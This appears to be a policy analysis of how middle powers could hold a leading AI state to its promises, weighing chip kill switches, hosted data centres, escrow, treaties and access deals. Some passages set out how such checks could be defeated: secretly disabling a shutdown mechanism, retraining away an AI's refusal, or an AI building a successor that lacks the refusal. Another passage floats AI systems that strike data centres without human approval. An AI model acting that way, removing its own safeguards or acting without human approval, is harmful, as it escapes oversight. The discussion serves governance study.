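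Chipmakers would have to build the switch into new chips. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), they would probably need to harden the chips during manufacture, and a mechanism that resists a determined attacker may be difficult to design. Chips already in use would have no switch. If the stock of chips doubled every year and every new chip had a switch, half the stock would have one after a year and three-quarters after two. Allies would therefore have to start years before they expected to rely on the switch.

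They would also have to check that the switches worked and that the United States had no large data centres without them. Kokotajlo's group estimates that large data centres hold about 99 per cent of the computing power useful for AI progress, which makes the search easier. Checking the chips is more intrusive. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose giving inspectors continuing physical access to chips and banning clusters larger than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, or their equivalent, outside monitored sites. The United States and China would run the proposed agreement through a council, which states with specific leverage over AI might later join. That could let a country like the Netherlands take part in the inspections.

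Allies would notice immediately if their access were cut off completely, but they might not notice if American companies kept selling them last year's model while the US government secretly used a much better one.

The American government could also try to defeat the switch. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* warns that a country breaking the deal might secretly disable the shutdown mechanism, or copy its models and research to another site before losing the data centres. It might set millions of expert-level AI systems to look for weaknesses in the checks. A kill switch would therefore be least reliable when allies most needed it, against a leader whose AI was far ahead.

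### Putting data centres within reach

A cruder method is to put data centres where a rival could easily seize or attack them. Under Plan A, the United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China would build its own in Canada. If the deal collapsed, each country could seize the other's sites without firing missiles at the other's homeland. Kokotajlo presumes that the staff would destroy the chips before an enemy could take them, so neither country would end up with them. Davidson mentions space as another place where data centres would be easy to attack.

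Patell and Guest suggest a gentler version, in which the United States keeps many of its chips in a country it doesn't control and uses them remotely. This is a form of *escrow*, in which a third party holds something valuable that the owner loses by breaking a promise. The host could seize the chips, destroy them or cut their power. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, other countries could probably confirm a shutdown from the site's power use. The host would need to keep hospitals' and banks' computers out of the same building.

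Compute-for-access also relies on a host's power over a data centre, but the host uses that power to threaten one company's investment. To restrain the American government, allies would need to hold a large share of all the computing power it relied on. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters were in the United States in May 2025. If the United States had 80 units of computing power at home and 20 in allied countries, losing the 20 would leave it with four-fifths of its total.

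The United States has security reasons to keep chips at home. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* points out that adversaries may increasingly target data centres to disrupt economies or pressure rivals, and that the choice of host country adds to the risk.

Countries hosting the data centres would want something in return. Kokotajlo suggests part-ownership and the right to see how the centres are used. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that Plan A treats third countries as minor complications, when Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would all bargain over access and security guarantees. This bargaining would disrupt the plan's timetable but give those countries an opportunity to secure better terms.

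American troops are another obstacle. Forethought's critique suggests keeping the owner's forces well away from the host country, so they can't defend the site. But Japan, South Korea and Germany have large American bases, so these countries would have to choose between secure control of the data centres and the protection of the troops.

### Whether allies would use a kill switch

According to the critique, the most worrying problem with Plan A is that a switch deters nobody if its holder would never use it. If the United States broke the deal and China destroyed the American data centres, China would lose its own in return, while the United States might already have copied its best models elsewhere. China might decide to race instead. Allies with few data centres would have less to lose, and they would already have lost access to the American models. But they would face retaliation from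 a far stronger state, and they would be destroying the data centres they wanted to use.

Suppose the leader values its data centres at 100 and the gains from coercing its allies at 40. The switch deters the leader only if there is at least a 40 per cent chance that the allies would use it and it would work. If the leader has a 50 per cent chance of disabling the switch first, the allies must be at least 80 per cent likely to use it.

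One remedy is to take the decision away from people. The critique suggests AI systems that would bomb the data centres without human approval if they detected a violation. Patell and Guest discuss a similar idea, *automatic degradation*, in which an American first strike would automatically cut the power to important military data centres. Their precedent is the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, under which UN sanctions would return automatically after a complaint of serious violations unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. But a mistaken bombing would be harder to reverse than mistaken sanctions, because governments can't quickly rebuild a destroyed data centre.

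Mistakes are likely because a violation may be hard to recognise. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, another critique of Plan A, contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, in which radar can detect missiles in flight. The evidence of a dangerous AI project might be the opinion of experts who often disagree. A country might also use its switch for unrelated reasons or because its leader was unstable, and Plan A has no set procedure for settling disputes before that happens. Kokotajlo replied that even this loose arrangement would be much better than the status quo.

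Accidents also become more likely as more countries hold a switch. If seven allies each had a 1 per cent chance a year of using theirs by mistake, the chance of at least one mistake in five years would be about 30 per cent. Requiring several countries to agree would lower that risk, but the leader could then block the switch's use by buying off a few of them.

A kill switch also gives both sides a reason to act first. An American government close to a decisive lead could free itself by disabling the switch or seizing the foreign sites. Allies that saw this coming would have to use the switch at once or lose it. A switch that only paused the chips would be safer, because allies could reverse a mistake, but a short pause would be a much smaller penalty.

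### AI that refuses to help coerce other states

Davidson's most ambitious proposal would prevent the leader from breaking its promise. Developers would build superintelligence to refuse any request to attack middle powers or interfere with their sovereignty. They could also build it to keep giving allies equal access to frontier AI.

In Davidson's optimistic case, this requires the United States to give up little. It could still grow as rich as it liked and defend itself, and seizing control of other nations isn't an important goal for it. In return, other countries would cooperate economically, leave its data centres alone and not threaten nuclear war.

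On the pessimistic view, an AI's refusal to attack middle powers would be binding only if the United States still could not attack them after retraining the AI, switching it off, training a stronger one, passing new laws or sending the army to destroy the computers running it. The United States would have to transfer military and political power to AI irrevocably, which Davidson admits might seem "insane" to Americans. Davidson compares verifying this to predicting who would win a civil war.

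Davidson thinks it is more realistic that people would give such AI control gradually, with no clear point after which they couldn't take it back. Allies would then not know when the promise had become binding, or when they could safely give up their other leverage. If the AI turned out to have a mistaken idea of what counts as coercion, people might no longer be able to correct it.

Patell and Guest identify several ways around an AI's refusal to help with an attack. Someone with the model's weights can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse. An AI that refuses might still help build a successor that wouldn't, or make discoveries that the army could turn into weapons without the AI's help. A full guarantee would have to cover all of this for every powerful AI system in the country, including secret ones. Developers would also have to build it in before the armed forces came to depend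 on the AI, and renew it with each new model.

A government can also change suppliers. Asplund writes in *$100B sovereign AI boom* that when Anthropic refused the Pentagon unrestricted military use of its model Claude, the administration told federal agencies to stop using it, and OpenAI signed its own deal. One developer's refusal would protect allies only if every other capable developer also refused.

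### Milder American measures

Patell and Guest's paper *Demonstrating Restraint* also examines steps the United States could start taking soon. Most of them could reassure allies as well as adversaries.

Developers could write respect for sovereignty into *model specifications*, the documents that set out how a model should behave. Patell and Guest think this would signal good intentions even if officials could easily get round it, but they doubt it could become a guarantee. Special hardware could prevent AI systems from having certain dangerous abilities, but the hardware might take several years to develop, and a system without obvious military skills could still do research that led to weapons.

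Presidents could appoint officials with a record of restraint, though Patell and Guest call this weak on its own because foreigners may not notice the record. Rules on internal use could require audits and limit who in government works with models that lack safeguards. Patell and Guest expect these rules to only slightly deter a leader from breaking a promise. More oversight of secret weapons programmes could reassure other countries, or alarm them by suggesting that new AI weapons were close.

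Congress could require presidents to consult it before using force, which would give opponents of an attack a formal chance to object. Patell and Guest think a law that gave Congress more authority over the decision would send a stronger signal, but the wording would matter. For example, a 2014 bill covered combat operations lasting more than a week by members of the armed forces, so it might not cover a quick attack by machines. Presidents can also hide some covert operations from most of Congress, possibly indefinitely.

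Another possible device is the *active shield*, a weapon that can fire only in response to an attack. If the weapon had to determine who attacked first, both sides would try to fool it. A narrower limit, such as making a missile disable itself over a particular country, would be easier to agree on and would make the weapon harder to fool. An ally could ask to be named as a protected country, but this would help only if most American weapons had the same limit.

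Patell and Guest think that probably no single near-term measure would be enough to reassure other countries, but that several together might work if those countries were unsure whether the United States would gain a decisive lead or abuse it. Reassuring a country that was confident the United States would do both would take a major policy effort and technical breakthroughs. American voters would probably mind a broken promise to Canada more than one to China, so the political penalty for breaking a promise should be somewhat larger when it was made to an ally.

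### Treaties, statutes and money

Allies could more easily obtain ordinary legal promises. Legislators would at least know about a ratified treaty, whereas Roosevelt's promises to Churchill were secret. After the June cut-off, the University of Surrey publicised a paper advising countries to negotiate access guarantees between governments rather than through commercial contracts, because a government order can override a contract.

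The exit clause largely determines how long a treaty protects an ally. Finke examined eight agreements on weapons and the environment and found none with specific conditions for ending the whole treaty. Most instead set terms for a single member to leave. New START, a nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, let either country leave on three months' notice if "extraordinary events" had endangered its supreme interests. A leader could probably cite a rival's breakthrough in AI as such an event. The Washington Naval Treaty was stricter, allowing no exit for about 14 years and requiring two years' notice.

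Negotiators could also omit the exit clause. Under the Vienna Convention, members generally can't withdraw from a treaty that doesn't mention withdrawal, unless they meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. But Finke warns that states are more likely to violate an agreement that leaves them too little freedom. For limits on AI development, Finke recommends a five-year term that members could extend by two years, with an exit for extraordinary events. An ally seeking access might do better with a fixed term that covers the years it fears most and allows no early exit.

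A statute is harder for a president to undo alone. Allies could ask Congress to exempt them from the export powers that the Commerce Department used against Anthropic. To cut them off, the government would then need a new law, another legal power or the developers' voluntary cooperation.

*Equity stakes* should rise in value as American companies pull ahead, so an ally that invested the billions or even trillions of dollars Davidson has in mind could grow richer as its bargaining power fell. But it would need to buy before the share price reflected the lead. Washington could also block the purchase or later freeze the shares. It might hesitate to do either while it still needed foreign investors, but it would have little reason to hesitate once it had a decisive lead.

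Money in escrow might not stop the leader from cheating, because AI could make the leader so rich that it would no longer mind losing the deposit. A deposit of $300 billion is about 1 per cent of America's yearly output today, but would be only 0.1 per cent if the economy grew tenfold. Patell and Guest suggest increasing the deposit over time, or depositing things that AI can't make more plentiful, such as historical treasures. The parties would also have to decide when to return the deposit, since the leader could behave well until then and cheat afterwards. A strong enough leader might take the deposit back by force.

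*Staged delivery* limits how much an ally can lose if the leader breaks its promise. If they trade chipmaking machines for model access in ten equal stages and the ally delivers first each time, the ally can lose at most a tenth of the machines without getting access in return. The arrangement stops working once the leader needs no more machines.

### What a leader with a decisive lead would still lose

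The devices differ most in what the leader would lose by breaking its promise after it had pulled decisively ahead:

| Device | Who could undo it | When to put it in place | Cost of a breach after a decisive lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kill switch in chips | American engineers or the military | During chip manufacture, years ahead | Most of the leader's computing power, if the switch still works |
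| Data centres on allied soil | The leader, by seizing the sites or moving the work home | About two years ahead | The computing power held there |
| AI that refuses to coerce | Anyone able to retrain or replace it | Before the military depends on AI | Possibly very high after a true transfer of power, otherwise little |
| Model specifications and internal rules | Developers or the administration | Now | Some delay and embarrassment |
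| Treaty | The president, usually after giving notice | Before the lead | Reputation |
| Statute | Congress | Before the lead | A domestic legal and political fight |
| Equity stake | The American government | Before share prices rise | Foreign investors' trust |
| Money in escrow | The leader, by force | When the deal begins | A sum it may no longer miss |
| Staged delivery | Either side | From the first delivery | Nothing, once it needs no more deliveries |

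Data centres on allied soil are the easiest of the stronger devices to obtain, because American developers already want to build some for commercial reasons. A host that controls the electricity can shut a site down without Washington agreeing to a kill switch. Each new site adds a little to what the leader could lose, but the total will be small while most of the chips stay in the United States.

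## Which leverage fades fastest and whether it has peaked

Customer demand is an ally's weakest leverage in late 2026, because American developers can sell scarce computing power to other customers. Leverage from controlling EUV machines fades most slowly, because no American company is close to making them. But an ally can also lose leverage when the leading state stops needing what it offers, even if nobody has replaced it. Allied support against China, for example, would lose much of its value if Washington and Beijing settled their differences.

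### The levers compared

The replacement times below are rough estimates. Construction schedules inform the figures for factories and data centres, and the others are judgements.

| Lever | Time the leader needs to replace it (estimate) | What speeds its loss | What could renew it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | 5 to 15 years | AI that speeds up engineering; an embargo that provokes a crash programme | Each new generation of machines |
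| Memory and advanced fabrication | 2 to 5 years for a large share | New factories in Indiana and Arizona | Keeping the newest processes at home |
| Hosted data centres | 1 to 2 years per site | Competing hosts; ageing chips | The developer's next expansion |
| Customer demand and market access | Almost none while chips are scarce | Growing American demand; rules that put Americans first | Plentiful chips; good rival models |
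| Testing expertise | 1 to 2 years | A stronger American testing body; missed launches | Early access to new models |
| Capital | Months | Developers' growing revenue | Building costs that outgrow American profits |
| Talent | 1 to 3 years | AI that does the research itself | Skills that AI still lacks |
| Diplomatic and military support against China | 10 years or more for bases, but the need could disappear sooner | A settlement between Washington and Beijing | Sharper rivalry, or a settlement that needs policing |

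### Why scarce chips weaken the buyer

Every answer from a frontier model takes computing time, unlike another copy of an office program, so a developer that stops serving Germans can use the same chips to serve others. Leicht concludes in *Cut Off* that a country can't count on being an "interested buyer" to secure access.

Suppose German customers pay a developer $10 billion a year, and customers on its waiting list would pay $9 billion for the same computing time. Leaving Germany then costs the developer only $1 billion a year. If the chips would stand idle after it left, leaving costs it the full $10 billion, minus what it saves on electricity.

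Leicht cites Anthropic's search for spare capacity in other companies' data centres, including one belonging to its rival xAI, as evidence of a shortage. But the search also suggests the shortage isn't absolute. According to Epoch AI, a research group, most AI computing power probably doesn't go to the frontier developers yet, so they can get more if their customers pay enough. But Epoch thinks the top developers may take a much larger share within a few years. After that, their computing power could grow only about as fast as chip production, and buyers would be in a worse position than now.

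Falling prices only partly help middle powers. A 2025 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that models small enough for a home computer matched frontier performance within a year. Leicht accepts that old abilities get cheap quickly, but argues that the newest ones keep getting more expensive. A ministry that wants to summarise documents can wait a year for a cheap model, but a bank whose attackers already have the newest one can't.

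Allied buyers may also have to compete with American ones on unequal terms. Leicht suggests that Washington could extend the idea behind the GAIN Act, a proposal to give Americans first refusal on American chips, to the output of models. Even without such a rule, developers would favour the customers who can earn the most from AI. Leicht doubts that these will be European companies, or governments that have never paid a million dollars for a subscription.

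Buyers get better terms when they have an alternative. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that two Chinese models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's fortune. Both are *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run. A British company that could switch to one of them can credibly refuse a high price. It has much less bargaining power if it needs the very best model and the developer has no capacity left to sell.

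### The force of European market rules

A government can also set conditions for selling in its market. Among the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied, only the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models. Across the sample, just 22 per cent of the relevant provisions are binding law.

The EU's data-protection law changed how companies behaved worldwide, which scholars call the *Brussels effect*. Companies rebuilt their data systems to comply and then had no reason to run a weaker version elsewhere. Schwab and colleagues describe a disagreement about whether AI rules will spread the same way. Christoph (2026) argues that a developer can sell one model everywhere and write the extra risk assessments only for Europe. Iradukunda (2025) argues that the EU's code of practice calls for safety measures in the model itself, and that customising a model for each market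 would cost too much.

Iradukunda's point is persuasive for frontier models, but only while their developers want to stay in Europe. In the German example, any rule that cost the developer more than $1 billion a year would make leaving profitable. A chip shortage therefore limits how strict the EU can be. Politics also limits the EU, which has repeatedly delayed implementing its AI Act, and Leicht considers enforcement against frontier developers politically fragile.

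Market rules are also better suited to getting information than access. The EU can make a developer test a model before selling it to Europeans, but it can't make the developer sell it, and a demanding test may delay the European launch. The rules don't apply to a model that the American government uses in secret. The EU could try to use them to bargain for access, for instance by offering faster approval to any developer that launches in Europe and the United States on the same day. That offer is worth most while developers have chips to spare.

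### Capital and talent

Allied countries have a lot of money to invest, but American developers can find most of what they need elsewhere. In June the Carnegie Endowment put the biggest American technology companies' spending on computing at about $670 billion for the year, or 2 per cent of the country's output. If a quarter of the $550 billion that Japan has pledged to invest in the United States went into AI over four years, it would come to about $34 billion a year, or 5 per cent of those companies' spending. The United States also attracted $285.9 billion in private AI investment, according to Stanford University's AI Index, as reported in Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026).

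The war in Iran raised the question of what would happen if Gulf investors pulled out of AI. An April analysis listed in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* concluded that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could disrupt their investment but probably wouldn't derail the building of data centres.

Foreign savings could become more important if the AI build-out kept accelerating. Worldwide spending on it is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and Epoch thinks a much faster expansion would require dramatic economic changes. But private funds own much of the money, so to use it as leverage, an allied government would have to persuade them to give up good returns for its foreign policy.

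Researchers are harder to replace than money, but governments have little control over them. Canada can only offer a Canadian scientist at a San Francisco laboratory a better job, not order them to leave. American developers value their foreign staff, and when the Commerce Department eased its June order on Anthropic's models, the first exemptions covered the company's foreign employees.

This leverage also depends on people continuing to do the research. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, has published an independent assessment of how much AI was speeding up research and development at Anthropic in October 2026. For a while, faster research may make the best scientists more valuable, because each can direct many AI agents. If the agents start choosing the experiments too, an offer of a hundred more researchers won't be worth much.

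### Support against China

Allies help the United States against China by providing military bases and diplomatic support and, most importantly, by refusing to sell China advanced chip technology. Epoch estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in chip supply as the United States. The allies' position in the supply chain therefore gives Washington more leverage over China than it gives the allies over Washington.

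South Korea's memory chips are a good example. South Korean companies make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, so their government can do a lot to keep China behind. Epoch expects the Chinese company Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and without foreign memory that figure could fall to about 1 per cent by 2028. Washington can compel some cooperation through its export rules, but willing allies also report evasion and don't look for loopholes.

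The value of allied support depends on how much Washington fears losing. Suppose this support raises America's chance of staying ahead by 10 percentage points, and Washington values staying ahead, rather than coming second, at 100. The support is then worth 10. If an understanding with Beijing made second place half as bad, the support would be worth 5.

The understandings reached in 2026 are much more limited than that. In September the two presidents agreed to set up a channel to discuss AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to US treasury secretary Scott Bessent, whose account appears in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report.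 BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes the outcome more broadly as minimum guardrails for AI safety.

Neither leader gave up the AI race. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted the technology to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Three days before they met, the Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Nvidia's second-tier H200 remained the best chip China could buy with a licence. Bessent said that the military agreement had nothing to do with competition and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead. Washington therefore needs allied export controls about as much as it did before the Shenzhen meeting.

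A trade settlement could change that more than a safety agreement could. If the United States sold China better chips in return for tariff cuts, it would have less need for Dutch and Japanese companies to give up sales there. The two countries had made no such deal by early December. BigGo Finance reported that their leaders had agreed to maintain the trade truce, which expires in January, but Reuters considered the question still open and expected the leaders to take it up at their next meeting, at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

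Allies can lose from a truce in other ways. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, judged that the May summit offered no relief to American allies struggling with a surge of Chinese exports. Washington and Beijing also have less need for a go-between when they talk directly, which weakens Tran's case that countries such as Singapore gain by staying uncommitted.

An ambitious agreement could help some allies, however. If the United States and China agreed to cap their computing power, each would want to know how many chips the other was getting. ASML knows where its lithography machines are, and TSMC knows how many chips it has made. Both governments might then want Dutch and Taiwanese cooperation, provided the allies got a place in the agreement before the superpowers settled it.

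### How far ahead the United States is

The American lead is largest in computing power. Epoch estimates that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 per cent to China, including chips made in China. Five American companies owned about 71 per cent of the total at the end of 2025, wherever it was located. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 per cent of the capacity of the largest American one.

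Smuggling makes China's share of AI computing power uncertain. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimated that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the computing power of leading AI chips at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. Epoch's middle estimate is that smuggled chips provided about a third of China's computing power, which would raise its share to roughly 7.5 per cent.

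The lead in models is much narrower. On Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Open-weight models have been about four months, or 8 points, behind the best closed models since January 2026. The leading score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, gaining 8 points would take nearly seven months, so the four-month figure may understate how far behind the open models are.

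Other tests show a wider gap. In April, CAISI (2026), the American government's testing body, placed the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis posted on LessWrong, found a lag of eight to ten months on private tests, whose questions developers are less likely to have trained on. Its data are patchy, and some of the tests it counted as private were partly public.

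Cybersecurity is one of the areas where China trails most clearly. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested the Chinese model K3 on a simulated 32-step attack, in which it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. In a separate set of 41 tasks, K3 never gained full control of the target program, while the best American models did so in 20 on average. But the gap is closing slowly. UK AISI had earlier estimated it at four to seven months for open models, down from six to ten in early 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

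A lag of a few months matters more when progress is fast. METR measures the length of tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long they take a skilled human. In November 2026 it reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models could handle tasks of up to 27 hours. At that rate, a model seven months ahead can complete tasks nearly four times as long. If the doubling time halved, a model with the same lead could complete tasks about 15 times as long.

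All these comparisons use models that outsiders can test, but developers also have better ones they haven't released. No public measurement tracks the gap between the two over time. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in early April and began selling a comparable model to the public on 9 June, which suggests a gap of at least two months in that case. If American developers' internal models were four months ahead of their public ones and Chinese developers released theirs immediately, a measured lag of seven months would mean an actual lag of 11 months.

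AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* argues that the gap between internal and public models could widen, because a company whose AI speeds up its own research has a strong incentive to keep that AI private. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* warns that a large gap would concentrate power and leave society less able to react. Such a gap would also make it harder for an ally to judge when to negotiate, because it would be estimating its remaining leverage from models the leader had already surpassed. Independent assessments from inside the laboratories, like METR's at Anthropic, would give allies better warning than public rankings.

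### Three tests of a past peak

If allied leverage has peaked, we would expect the leading state to be offering its allies worse terms than before, no longer making concessions when they threaten it, and replacing what they supply.

Terms of access to the strongest models have worsened. In early 2026, a British company could generally buy the best American models at the same time as its American competitors. By September, Anthropic was giving Mythos 5.1 only to selected American organisations. The Dutch position has also weakened, because the Netherlands negotiated its export controls in 2023 but now faces limits that Congress is about to impose. Countries that host data centres haven't seen a similar decline, because they never had guaranteed access to frontier models. And the UK AI Security Institute regained its early access in October.

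A country can be offered worse terms without having lost leverage. The United States halted its technology deal with Britain less than three months after signing it, although neither country's power had changed much. Worse terms can also be temporary. Western Europe got better financial terms in 1948 than Britain had in 1945, because Washington had become more afraid of the Soviet Union.

There is little evidence about whether threats work, because allies have hardly made any. Keir Starmer asked for an exemption from the June order and did not get one. Britain's lobbying in October may have worked, but it involved no public threat. The Dutch protested against the MATCH Act, and Congress softened the bill without dropping it. None of these governments threatened to withhold something that the United States needed. A clearer example of a failed threat comes from early 1943, when Britain held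 back its atomic scientists and the Americans responded by ending the exchange.

In December 1942, Vannevar Bush wrote a memo weighing how much each British or Canadian threat would delay the American bomb. The same test is a good way to judge how easily the United States could replace what other countries provide for AI today. It could easily replace most foreign customers and investors. Losing British testers would be a nuisance, but a smaller one each year as CAISI grows. Losing South Korean memory would be serious for at least a few years. Losing Dutch machines and servicing would stop the United States and its suppliers from expanding their most advanced chip production, because they would have no substitute.

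By these tests, leverage from customers has probably peaked, and leverage from testing may have too. Leverage from memory and fabrication is past its peak only if the planned American factories open on time. Replacement of EUV machines has barely begun, and no ally has threatened to withhold them.

### Four views of the window

Brookings' description of middle powers as "already late" fits some countries better than others. A country that offers only customers and investment has probably missed its best chance, unless chips become plentiful. The United States has most of the computing power and has shown that it can decide which foreigners use the strongest models, but it still can't produce the chips without its allies. People who believe the window has closed for everyone must argue that allied governments will never dare to use this dependence as leverage. Those governments' record supports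 that view, though one that was afraid to risk a trade dispute in 2026 might act differently if it feared for its independence.

Leicht and Davidson hold that the window is open but narrowing. This view best fits the chip supply chain, where the time to use a lever may run out before the leader can replace it. A Dutch embargo would take effect so slowly that it would have to begin by the end of 2027 to prevent a decisive lead at the end of 2028. An embargo begun in 2028 would be too late to change the outcome, even though ASML would still have its monopoly.

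On a more hopeful view, which draws on Davidson's economic reasons for doubting a decisive lead, allied leverage will grow as AI moves from software into factories, laboratories and power stations. The Carnegie Endowment expects companies and governments worldwide to invest almost $1 trillion in data centres, so demand for sites is strong. If American power grids can't keep up, developers will have to build more abroad.

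Forecasts suggest that this would help hosts without changing the balance much. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts Europe's share of the world's AI computing power by 2031 at about 5 per cent, China's at 15 per cent and that of all other countries outside the United States at 11 per cent. That leaves nearly 70 per cent for the United States, about what it has now. Europe's 5 per cent would still be 21 gigawatts, enough for many compute-for-access deals. But projects already planned outside Europe, China and the United States total more than that, so a developer that disliked Europe's terms could choose another host.

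Factories may give allies a stronger position, because a skilled workforce and a network of suppliers take longer to copy than a data centre. However, this leverage would arrive late, and it would fade sooner if robots could build new factories quickly. An ally that is counting on it has good reason to follow Leicht's advice and keep its industrial companies, but it also needs enough protection until the leader wants what those companies make.

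The last view is that no decisive lead will come, because AI spreads too quickly. Some evidence for this view came in summer 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Moonshot AI's K3 had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding (building the parts of software that users see). Moonshot let anyone download K3 soon afterwards. In December, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reported that the next version had taken 93 days to reach the level of a closed American model, but was 11 or 12 points behind the best ones on a separate index.

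If followers always catch up within a year, allies have less reason to hurry. They could buy or download a slightly older model and keep most of their bargaining power for later. The record since 2023 supports this view, but American developers were selling their best models to almost anyone during that period. Leicht attributes part of the fast followers' success to distillation of those models, and expects developers to restrict it.

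Chinese developers would then have to rely more on their own research, with a small fraction of America's computing power. They might manage, since a chip shortage gives them a reason to use each chip more efficiently. But an ally that relies on their models also needs the developers to keep giving them away, and no agreement with Beijing requires this.
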